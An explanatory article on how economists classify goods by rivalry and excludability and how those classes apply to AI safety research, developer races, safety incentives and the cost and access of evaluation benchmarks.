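# Rivalrous Resources and Public Goods in AI Safety

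## How economists classify goods and what each class predicts

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. This work draws on resources that many parties want at once: test questions, knowledge of the flaws in AI systems, computing time for audits, expert attention and public trust. Economists classify goods by two properties. A resource is rivalrous when one party's use leaves less of it, or less of its value, for others. It is excludable when someone can keep others from using it at a reasonable cost. Together, these properties define four classes of goods, and for three of them, economic theory predicts a characteristic failure when people act independently.

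### Two properties and four classes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates rivalry with a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat if Bob eats it, and a Bruckner symphony, which Sally can enjoy just as much if Bob listens too. For excludability, it compares land, which an owner can fence, with a streetlight, which shines on neighbours whether or not they paid for it.

Economists developed the classification over about twenty years. In 1954, Paul Samuelson described what he called a collective consumption good, where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good". This definition covers only non-rivalry. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959, though summaries often credit Samuelson with both properties. Samuelson recognised that his model described an extreme. He called it a "polar case" in a 1955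 follow-up paper, excerpted in *Social Goods*, a page from the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), and gave an outdoor circus and national defence as examples.

Many goods fall between that extreme and ordinary private property, and in 1965 James Buchanan described some of them in his theory of clubs. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of primers on economists, explains the theory with a swimming pool. Some people own a pool, but others who want to swim don't need one to themselves, and a club can share a pool among its members and keep everyone else out. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added the remaining class, common-pool resources such as fisheries and groundwater, where whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest and it is hard to keep users out.

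| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: street lighting |

In AI safety, an hour of computing time for an outside audit is a private good, and a report of a system's flaws that a few companies share in confidence is a club good. A public test that becomes less informative as developers train on its questions is a common-pool resource, and a published safety technique is a public good.

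### Why a class belongs to a use and not to an object

The Ostroms also treated rivalry and excludability as ranging from low to high, rather than as simply present or absent. A swimming pool is close to non-rivalrous with three people in it but not with sixty, which is one reason clubs limit their membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even in a half-empty cinema, Sally may sit in front of Bob and block part of his view.

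Whether people can be excluded from using a good depends on technology and law as much as on the good itself. Broadcasters once had no easy way to stop anyone with a radio from tuning in, but now they do. Cars are excludable because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves; they would stop being excludable if locks became expensive or the state stopped prosecuting theft. People who have permission to use something may also lack the means to use it. A foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems under open-source licences remain out of reach for people who lack the data, computers and expertise to run them.

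One object can also fall into two classes. The political scientist Margaret McKean, writing for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, classifies an environmental sink, such as air that absorbs smoke, as a public good at a given instant but a common-pool resource over time. What people put into it this year reduces what it can absorb later. Information is similar. Copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that the work of curating, documenting and hosting it is rivalrous.

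Sources disagree somewhat about how much rules determine a good's class. Elinor Ostrom separated the nature of a good from its ownership, so she considered a fishery a common-pool resource whether a government, a company, a village or nobody owns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts legal and social norms among the things that determine the class. A well-guarded fishery is therefore a well-managed common-pool resource in Ostrom's terms, but closer to a private good under the encyclopedia's definition. This difference is largely one of wording, since under either definition nobody can predict much about a fishery or a dataset without knowing who uses it, for what, and under which rules.

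Private goods are the simplest case. Anyone who wants a loaf of bread has to pay for it, so buyers weigh the full cost of what they take, and sellers are paid for what they make. The result may be unfair to people with little money, but nobody has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

### Public goods and the shortfall in supply

Suppose five laboratories can all use the same stock of published research. When the stock is G units, each lab gains 10 − G from the next unit, so each unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs 6. A lab acting alone buys units until its own gain falls to the cost, at 10 − G = 6, or G = 4. Because all five labs use the same stock, no lab gains by adding to it once it reaches four units, no matter who paid for them.

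At that point one more unit would cost 6 and be worth 6 to each lab, or 30 to the five together. For a loaf of bread, efficiency requires that the buyer's own benefit from the last loaf equal its cost. Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so Samuelson's condition is that supply should grow until the sum of their benefits from the last unit equals its cost. Here that means 5 × (10 − G) = 6, or G = 8.8. The labs' joint gain, after costs, is 136 at four units and 193.6 at 8.8.

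Economists call supply below the Samuelson level underprovision. It occurs in this example because a lab captures only a fifth of the value of the research it pays for. A good's appropriability is the share of its social value that goes to its producer. When appropriability is low, producers stop before supply reaches the Samuelson level.

An agreement would help, but each lab has a reason to break it. Suppose the five labs promise to supply 1.76 units each, for a total of 8.8. If they all keep the promise, each comes out 38.7 ahead, compared with 27.2 if they split the cost of the four units they would supply without an agreement. A lab that breaks its promise while the others keep theirs still has 7.04 units to read, pays nothing, and comes out 45.6 ahead. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from a resource while leaving its cost to others. If all five labs reason this way, the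 total supply falls back to four units.

The gap widens as the number of beneficiaries grows. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, shows that when the parties are identical, the total amount they supply independently stays constant as their number grows, while the ideal amount rises. In the example, the ideal amount is 7 units for two labs and 9.7 for twenty, but the labs supply a total of 4 in both cases.

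A government could in principle tax the labs and buy the missing research, but it would have to know how much each lab values each unit of research. A lab that expects to pay in proportion to its stated benefit will understate it. Theorists have designed schemes, such as the Groves-Clarke mechanism, in which nobody can gain by lying. Each party reports its net value for the project, and the project goes ahead if the reports sum to at least zero. Each party also receives a payment equal to the sum of everyone else's reports, or pays that amount if the sum is negative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mechanism is expensive because the payments have to be large.

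### When one party gains enough to pay for everyone

The labs in the example do supply something. Four units are worth 32 to a single lab and cost 24, so any one lab would pay for all four if no other lab did. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group will probably get some of a shared good if at least one member's own gain exceeds the whole cost, and he called such a group privileged.

If the price of a unit rises to 11, the group is no longer privileged. The first unit is worth at most 10 to any one lab, so no lab buys it, even though the five together value it at almost 50 and the ideal amount for the group is 7.8 units. If one of the five is instead a larger lab that gains 16 − G from the next unit, it buys five units on its own. That is well short of the new ideal of nine, but much better than none.

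After paying 55, the big lab is 12.5 better off, while each of the four small labs gains 37.5 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and apologised for the word's moral overtones. He thought medium-sized groups, where no member would pay for everything but each one's contribution is noticeable, might or might not supply the good. He expected large groups, where nobody notices whether a given member contributes, to supply none of it without coercion or some separate inducement.

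Separate inducements can work well. In the eighteenth century, a ship could use a lighthouse without paying, but not a port, and Britain often financed its lighthouses by charging ship owners dues at the ports. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that great powers might act as a privileged group for AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves. They add that uncoordinated action by these powers could intensify a race between them, which Olson's arithmetic leaves out.

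### When contributions do not simply add up

A unit from one lab is often not as good as a unit from another, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished the ordinary case, where the total matters, from two others. Under a weakest-link rule everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule everyone gets the level of the largest. Varian illustrates all three cases with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined effort of its builders. If the wall varies in height, the attackers will come over at the lowest point. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

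Under the weakest-link rule, raising the level in the first example by one unit requires all five labs to pay, at a total cost of 30. Samuelson's condition becomes 5 × (10 − G) = 30, so the ideal level is 4. Each lab is willing to go to 4 if the others do. No lab gains by free-riding, because cutting its own effort lowers the level it enjoys itself.

But 4 is only the best of many stable outcomes. If everyone is at 2, no lab gains by going to 3 alone. Hirshleifer thought it reasonable to expect the highest stable level, and Varian shows that it is the only outcome when the parties move in turn and can see each other's choices. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies parties who know their own costs but not those of others, and finds that even the best equilibrium is then inefficient. Intuitively, each party has to allow for another having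 high costs and stopping early, which would waste any effort above that point. Varian also finds that when costs differ, a system that depends on its weakest link becomes less reliable as more parties join, because the party with the highest cost sets the level. A system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable, because the party with the lowest cost sets the level.

Under the best-shot rule, one lab does all the useful work and any smaller effort is wasted. With a constant unit cost of 6, the result is the same as in the ordinary case, with one lab supplying 4 units against an ideal of 8.8. Hirshleifer found that best-shot rules make underprovision worse, and this happens here when costs rise with effort. Suppose a lab's first unit costs almost nothing and, after it has produced x units, the next one costs x. If contributions add up, the five labs each produce some of the low-cost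 early units and together reach 8.3, against an ideal of 9.6. If only the largest contribution counts, one lab has to produce every unit itself at rising cost, so it stops at 5, against an ideal of 8.3.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested the theory on experimental subjects in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. They report that when subjects moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When subjects chose simultaneously, which is harder, they still made partial progress towards the ideal.

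The right legal remedy also depends on how efforts combine. Where efforts add up, Varian shows that a court can get the right result by fining the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost for the losses a failure causes the others. In the weakest-link case, this kind of strict liability is not enough in general, and the court has to set a standard of care for everyone and hold liable anyone who falls below it.

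### What people do in the laboratory

The simple model of free-riding is too gloppy a guide to be taken literally.

People give more to public goods than they would if they were purely selfish, though less than would be best for the group. In a typical experiment of the kind the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, ten students receive €10 each and decide privately how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among all ten. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with €20. If nine give everything and one gives nothing, the one who gives nothing leaves with €28. A purely selfish player therefore gives nothing, and if all ten are selfish, each leaves with €10.

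In practice, some players do give nothing, some give everything, and many fall in between. Total contributions are usually 40% to 60% of the ideal. They decline when the same people play repeatedly, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face.

Part of the decline may come from players learning that they earn more by holding back. Another part seems to come from people who are willing to give as long as others do, but stop when they see that others don't. Experimenters have also found that increasing group size can raise contributions, which contradicts Olson's argument because it implies that bigger groups should do worse.

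Outside the laboratory, people also pay for things they could have for free. Listeners to an American public radio station pledged more when the station told them about another donor's large gift. Studies of public radio also found that government funding only partly replaces private giving, with an extra dollar from the government reducing private contributions by 12 to 19 cents.

### Common-pool resources and overuse

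The danger with a common pool is overuse. Suppose five users share a resource and each use is worth 12 minus the total number of uses. Each use is then worth 9 if the total is 3, but only 1 if the total is 11. The users' joint gain is the total multiplied by the value of each use, and it peaks at 36, when there are 6 uses worth 6 each.

Five users acting independently will go past 6 uses in total. If they share 6 uses equally, each has 1.2 and gains 7.2. A user who then expands to 3.6 gains almost 13, while each of the other four drops from 7.2 to about 4.3. The user who expands collects the whole value of the extra uses but bears only part of the damage. All five have the same incentive, and they settle at 2 uses each, which makes 10 uses worth 2 apiece and a joint gain of 20. Economists call this overuse, which means use beyond the level that maximises the users' joint benefit. With fifty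 users, the total would be nearly 12 and the joint gain less than 3.

Garrett Hardin made this logic famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all, which its herders were bound to ruin. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could save a shared resource, an inference Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career refuting. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes Hardin's pasture, an open-access resource with no rules, from the many real pastures, forests and fisheries where a defined group of users makes its own rules.

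Her evidence came from the field as well as the laboratory. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers whose records her colleagues analysed, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. In a dataset that grew to 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmer-run systems generally outperformed government-run ones. They tended to be in better repair, share water more fairly and produce more rice. The fishery figures cover only the few cases with adequate records, out of more than 500 case studies the team screened, but they are enough to refute the claim that users can never manage a shared resource on their own.

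Ostrom described eight broad features that lasting arrangements tend to share, after failing to find any particular rule that explained their success. The features include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, a say for users in making the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. A later review of over 100 studies found that about two thirds supported the list.

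Her laboratory work helps explain when the pessimists are right. With Roy Gardner and James Walker, she gave eight subjects tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on what everyone put in. Theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the shared investment, although 36 would have earned the group the most. Subjects who could not communicate put in even more than 64. They did worse than theory predicted, whereas people in public-goods experiments start out doing better.

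This changed when subjects could talk between rounds. They often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although nothing forced them to. When the experimenters gave subjects only the power to fine each other, they used it so often that the fines cost more than they gained. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum return after deducting the fines.

Weakly enforced rules from outside can protect a shared resource less well than discussion among its users. In an experiment in rural Colombia, villagers from five communities discussed how much to take from an imaginary forest, while villagers from five others faced an official limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. Those under the official limit took more. But Ostrom noted that many groups of users had struggled and failed. Strangers who cannot talk to one another or build up a reputation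 overuse shared resources, roughly as Hardin feared.

### Club goods and needless exclusion

Excluding people who don't pay solves the problem of getting users to pay, but it creates another problem. Suppose a facility costs 12 to build, and three users value access to it at 10, 6 and 2. It has room for all three, so once it is built, an additional user costs nothing. The users' combined value of 18 exceeds the building cost, so the facility is worth building.

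If the owner has to charge everyone the same price, only a price of 6 raises the 12 needed, with two users paying. At any higher price, one of them drops out. At a lower price that is still above 2, the same two users pay less than 12 in total. At 2, all three would join but pay only 6 in total. So the owner charges 6, and the user who values access at 2 stays out, although admitting that person would cost nothing. The group gains 4 after costs, when it could have gained 6.

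In a chapter published online by Econlib as *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan noted that excluding anyone from an existing pure public good is inefficient, though he also called the pure definition "highly restrictive". When a facility becomes crowded, each additional member leaves less for the others, so some exclusion is justified. A new member of a club reduces what the others pay but adds to the crowding, and the club is at its best size when the gain and loss from one more member are equal.

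Charging each user a different price would remove the waste. Prices of 7, 4 and 1 would also raise 12, and everyone would join. But the owner would have to know how much each user values access, and users have an incentive to understate it.

Opening the facility to everyone does not solve the problem if nobody has built it yet. The facility costs 12 and is worth at most 10 to any one user, so none of the three will build it alone, and they are not what Olson calls a privileged group. They could still agree to share the cost, but each would do best to let the other two pay.

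## Safety research that others can use

AI safety includes several kinds of goods, although people often call it simply a public good. For example, a developer can publish a paper describing a training method that makes a chatbot less likely to help someone build a weapon. Applying the method to a particular model then takes engineers, data and computing time. If this works, it lowers the risk of an attack.

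A safety method is non-rivalrous because any number of developers can use it at once. It is excludable while its discoverer keeps it secret, since the discoverer can share it with partners and deny it to rivals, as with a club good. Once the discoverer publishes it, the method becomes a public good.

Unlike the method itself, the labor of applying it is a private good. An engineer who spends a week retraining one company's model can't spend that week on another's, and the company decides which model the engineer works on. The retrained model is closer to a club good, since the company can serve it to many customers and cut off those who don't pay.

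Whether a reduction in risk is a public good depends on who would otherwise have been harmed. If a travel agency's chatbot stops inventing refund rules, most of the benefit goes to the agency and its customers, who can pay for it. If a model stops helping people build weapons, even people who have never used it benefit. This is a public good in the strict sense, because nobody can exclude them from the benefit or use up their share. It can be in short supply even when the methods for producing it are free, because retraining a model can be expensive.

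### Public knowledge from private inputs

Blomquist and colleagues, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, classify the resources in much the same way. They consider the compute, funding and specialised talent behind safety research rivalrous and excludable, and the resulting knowledge largely public. Intellectual property can delay a technique's spread, but they expect the technique to influence practice across the field eventually, because AI researchers have usually posted their papers openly and shared code.

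They also warn that safety work is hard to separate from work on capabilities (what an AI system can do), a problem they call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could help overseers catch dangerous behaviour, but it could also help developers build more powerful and riskier applications. Some safety work, such as shutdown mechanisms and incident-handling procedures, seems easy to separate. Reliability improvements and alignment research (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend) are much more entangled with capabilities. Evaluation frameworks appear on both of their lists, which suggests that the boundary is blurry.

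Entanglement should encourage research and discourage sharing. Suppose a result costs a lab 6 to find and is worth 8 to it in product improvements. The lab will do the research without any help. But if it would lose 3 in advantage over its rivals by publishing, it will keep the result to itself, even if four other labs would each gain 5 from reading it. Blomquist and colleagues note that governments may likewise keep safety tools private to stay ahead of other countries.

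Calling AI safety a public good may itself cause problems. If everyone expects companies to share their findings, companies have less reason to fund the research. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that treating safety as everybody's responsibility could make it harder to hold the leading developers accountable.

### Which parts one country could supply alone

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), an article for the research project AI Impacts, divides the problem according to how countries' efforts combine, using a taxonomy by the economist Scott Barrett. Some goods in the taxonomy depend on the total effort, some on the weakest and some on the best. Countries supply a fourth kind by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. The fifth kind is common standards, where countries only need to do the same thing.

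Wulfsohn imagined governments, rather than companies, leading the development of superintelligent AI. In that case, solving the technical problems, such as how to keep control of it, would be a "single best effort" good, like defending the Earth against an asteroid. One country may benefit enough to justify paying for the whole effort, which is Olson's exception, so Wulfsohn expected a substantial attempt as long as countries weren't racing each other.

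A government that controlled a superintelligent system might keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies, and fear of this could start a race in which everyone skimps on safety. Barrett considers agreements on mutual restraint hard to enforce, though the taboo on using nuclear weapons has held since 1945.

The optimistic half of this analysis does not apply as easily when companies do the research. Suppose research that costs $1 billion reduces expected global losses by $100 billion. A country that would bear 4% of those losses gains $4 billion and might pay for the research on its own. A company whose owners would bear 0.1% gains $100 million, so it would need some other reason to pay.

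Even a breakthrough that everyone can use may not be enough. Blomquist and colleagues treat breakthroughs as best-shot goods, but they treat basic safety and monitoring as weakest-link goods because unsafe development in any one country could put all the others at risk.

### When safety pays for itself

One reason for a company to pay is that unsafe products are bad for business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe three sources of pressure: customers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. They thought this pressure was the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, but judged it weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't pay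 damages beyond what it owns.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how far commercial pressure leads companies to invest in safety. One provider supplies a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The language model cuts the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms then lose reputation or face penalties. Both the provider and the firms can make accidents rarer by collecting data for safety training.

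The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the language model. Next, each firm decides how much of its own safety data to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the competition for customers, because players anticipate later steps when making earlier choices.

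A firm chooses its total stock of safety data, x, to minimise approximately Ab/x^β + λx. The first term is the profit it loses through accidents, and the second is the cost of the data. Here b is the size of the accident penalty, β is how quickly accidents decline with more data, λ is the price of data, and A is how much profit the firm loses when its costs per sale rise. The best choice is x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), so firms invest more in safety when A is larger.

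Competition makes A large. A firm with lower accident costs earns more on each sale and takes customers from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when customers switch firms, so firms invest more than is best for their joint profit. With five firms, a product similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm ends up with about 1.9 times the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

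That isn't necessarily too much for society. If the benchmark also includes what consumers gain from the products, the excess is only about 9%, and with a similarity of 0.5 the firms fall about 3% short. Neither benchmark counts the harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider may invest too little in safety data. The data help every firm at once, but the provider pays for them before negotiating fees, and bargaining then gives it only part of what the firms gain. Suppose a data point costs the provider 1 and a firm 4, and each of five firms wants the equivalent of 20 points of its own data. The provider's data fit the firms' tasks less well, so n of its points are worth only √n of a firm's own.

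The industry needs the fewest points in total when the provider contributes 100, which count as 10 for every firm, and each firm adds 10. But a provider that gets half the gains through a flat subscription fee stops at 25 points, which count as only 5 for every firm, so each firm adds 15. The provider contributes 75 fewer points than before, and the firms together add 100 more.

In this example, every firm's chatbot is just as safe either way, so the provider's underinvestment wastes money without adding risk. But when the firms add nothing of their own, the provider's choice determines how safe the chatbots are, and underinvestment leads to more accidents.

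The firms would collectively gain by paying the provider to do more, but they don't do this when they negotiate fees separately. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider might help. In the model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, though strict ones could lead firms to stop using the language model or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, accidents become steadily rarer as training data accumulate, the penalty for having too little data is modest, and the firms that use the language model bear the costs. The risk of a catastrophe might not fall so predictably, and most of the victims could be people outside the market.

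### Who pays to prevent rare disasters

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly distinguishes frequent accidents from rare disasters. A developer that stops its chatbot from making up facts gains customers, so competition encourages that kind of safety work. Preventing a disaster that may never happen brings no dependable advantage, least of all to a start-up under pressure to grow this year.

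Two features of research make the shortfall worse. Ideas spread to competitors more easily than machines do, so a company that pays for a new safety idea may soon see rivals using it. Exploratory research also requires a large investment before anyone knows whether it will work.

Trout thinks these problems matter less for small improvements to established methods. Companies have put a lot of work into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and still rely on it. The shortage is more likely in exploratory work, such as attempts to design AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

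Trout proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that developers own together and that could fund research for all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so the case for the mandate deserves some caution, but the argument about spillovers doesn't depend on that case. Trout concedes that insurers wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products, so the proposal would address only part of the shortage of research.

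In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, which is some evidence that it is neglected. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included work on biased AI, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. However, the survey measured opinions about priorities, not spending.

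Trout also points to news reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI, although it may have continued some of the team's work.

The spending figures are huge but not very informative about safety. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than half its budget. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the company's investor prospectus, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

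These totals cover all purposes. Even a separate figure for safety would be hard to interpret, because much safety work also improves the product, and companies can describe capabilities advances as safety work. Testing for underprovision would also require estimating what the research is worth to everyone else.

Developers publish some of their methods. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, which replaces some human feedback in training with feedback from an AI system. Tsoy includes it among the techniques that providers and firms can use to make models safer. This is the kind of spillover Trout has in mind. The methods that developers withhold are harder to observe.

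AI companies' own statements also need careful reading. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, describes how the company is working towards its voluntary safety commitments. But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety in its prospectus. If so, someone who reads only the prospectus could underestimate what the company is prepared to spend.

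All this fits the prediction that companies underinvest in preventing rare disasters, but it doesn't reveal how large the shortfall is.

### A shared margin of tolerable risk

The argument so far treats lower risk as something to supply. An alternative is to treat tolerable risk as something that risky acts use up. Suppose people will tolerate a 1% chance of disaster per year, and each launch of a powerful model adds a quarter of a percentage point. Four launches use up the full 1%, so a fifth developer can't launch without exceeding what people will accept. On this view, tolerable risk is a common-pool resource as long as nobody can easily stop further launches.

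The two views predict different failures. If lower risk is a public good, too few people will pay for it, and the natural remedy is to fund safety work and share the results. If there is a margin to use up, developers will launch too many risky models, and someone has to limit launches and decide which developers get to make them.

Public goods and rivalrous resources also differ in what one careful developer can achieve. A lab that publishes a safety method helps others even if nobody else contributes, but if it postpones a launch, a rival may take the part of the margin it frees up.

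But a margin of this kind exists only where something sets a limit, such as a law, a treaty or the public's patience. Suppose there is no limit, and each launch has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. The first launch lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 90%, and the second lowers it to 81%. The second launch therefore does slightly less damage than the first, whereas an extra boat in a fishery does more damage when there are already many boats. The first launch also doesn't stop anyone else from launching. Each launch is an ordinary case of one party harming others without compensating them.

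Even when people want a limit, they have to agree on its size before they can divide it, and they disagree about how large the risks are and whether some of them exist. The public-good view has a similar difficulty, since people have no market price by which to judge how much risk reduction is worth buying.

The views are compatible if one applies to research and the other to launches. Research is a public good once published, while each launch leaves less room for others under any limit that exists. Funding research and keeping launches within the limit would therefore take separate measures.

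### Would developers cooperate if others did?

On either view, each developer would like the others to be more careful. It is less clear whether a developer would be careful itself if it could count on the others to be. Askell and colleagues analyse this with two companies that can either develop AI responsibly or cut corners. The illustrative numbers below show one company's payoffs.

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
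|---|---|---|
| **Company takes care** | 6 | 0 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 8 | 2 |

This company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. If the rival is in the same position, both cut corners and get 2 each, although they could have had 6 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose customers punish a company that is less careful than its rival, so that cutting corners while the rival takes care is worth 5 instead of 8. The company then does best by doing whatever its rival does. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the rival takes care, taking care is worth 6p on average and cutting corners is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), so the company should take care if p is above two thirds.

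Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is greater trust, meaning a higher p. The other four change the payoffs: more to gain when everyone is careful, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from cutting corners alone, and a worse outcome when everyone cuts corners. For example, if the payoff for being careful alone in the assurance game were 1 instead of 0, the company would need a p of only one half. In the original prisoner's dilemma, no p is high enough to make cooperation the better choice.

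Askell and colleagues therefore consider the stag hunt easier to solve. They add that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a company that cheats can expect others to retaliate later. Cooperation is harder in a close race, where cutting corners is more likely to change who leads.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025, a working paper corrected and extended in November 2026) argues that developing transformative AI is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma. A developer can gain a decisive lead by pressing on if its rivals hold back, and holding back could make it obsolete if they don't. Dasdan does not claim to have established that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. The 2026 version contains computer-checked proofs of what follows from such payoffs, but whether real developers face them is an empirical question.

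Dasdan also acknowledges work that supports the opposite conclusion. A formal model by Abraham and colleagues produces a prisoner's dilemma in only part of its range and an assurance game elsewhere, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust.

It could also be neither, because a developer that expects to win might prefer the race to an agreement in which everyone holds back. The parties would then have no common interest in stopping. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last. This reply works only if the risk of catastrophe is large enough and developers take it into account.

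According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer) whether or not other developers do. It will take the other steps under the heading "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. It also claims that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. This suggests Anthropic thinks that holding back alone would seriously weaken its competitive position.

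A company in an assurance game would be expected to offer to hold back if everyone else does, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer, since it also prefers general restraint to none. Its behavior would reveal which game it was in only after an agreement, if all its rivals complied and it could break the rules unnoticed. In an assurance game it would still comply, so reliable information about its rivals would be enough to sustain the agreement. But in a prisoner's dilemma it would cheat, so the agreement would also need inspections and penalties.

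## Evaluation datasets: who pays to build them and who can be kept out

To check whether a developer has kept a safety agreement, evaluators need a way to measure what its models can do. They often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Good tasks are expensive to write but cost almost nothing to copy.

### What a hard test costs

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, illustrates the expense of building an evaluation dataset. The research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems, with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

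A LessWrong commenter on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the cost of building FrontierMath. Authors earned $300 to $1,000 per problem, and the commenter estimated $400,000 to $2 million for the whole project, assuming about 1,000 problems. OpenAI had ordered 300, for which the same method gives roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million.

Validation takes more work. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark contained errors. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Validation is probably harder for safety questions on which experts disagree, because mathematics problems at least have definite answers.

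A benchmark also needs new questions as models improve, because a question that every leading model can answer no longer helps compare them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the cost of a question rises more and more steeply with its difficulty. Whoever writes a hard question has to know the field deeply, understand how AI systems fail and be good at designing tests, and few people can do all three. Esposito and Zhang think ten thousand less expert writers can't replace a hundred experts, because most of the questions they wrote would be too easy.

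The labour data come from micro1, which supplies expert evaluators to the AI industry. They cover over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

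The high pay is consistent with a shortage of experts but isn't strong evidence of one. micro1 sells the labour that Esposito and Zhang describe as scarce. Its tasks include AI training as well as evaluation, so the pay may partly reflect developers' demand for training data.

Some hard test questions cost little to produce. Epoch AI has also assembled a test from 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A computer can check any proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so nobody has to write an answer key or keep one secret. Another project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch had AI translate the other 18. Few safety questions can be checked this way. For example, no program can certify whether a chatbot's advice would really help someone make a biological weapon.

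### Who gets to see the questions

The owner of a test can choose how much of it to reveal.

| Access | People without access | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Nobody | Confidence that models haven't trained on the questions |
| Open questions, hidden answers | Everyone except the organiser lacks the answers | Outside checks of the answer key |
| Privately held | Anyone the owner doesn't admit | Outside checks of the questions, and replication without the owner's help |
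| Classified by a government | Anyone without clearance, sometimes including the model's developer | All of the above, and often the results |

Open tests get the most scrutiny. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) reports on an examination of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions in English. Researchers found that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those requiring geographic knowledge were about North America or Europe. The drawback of openness is contamination, in which test items, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data.

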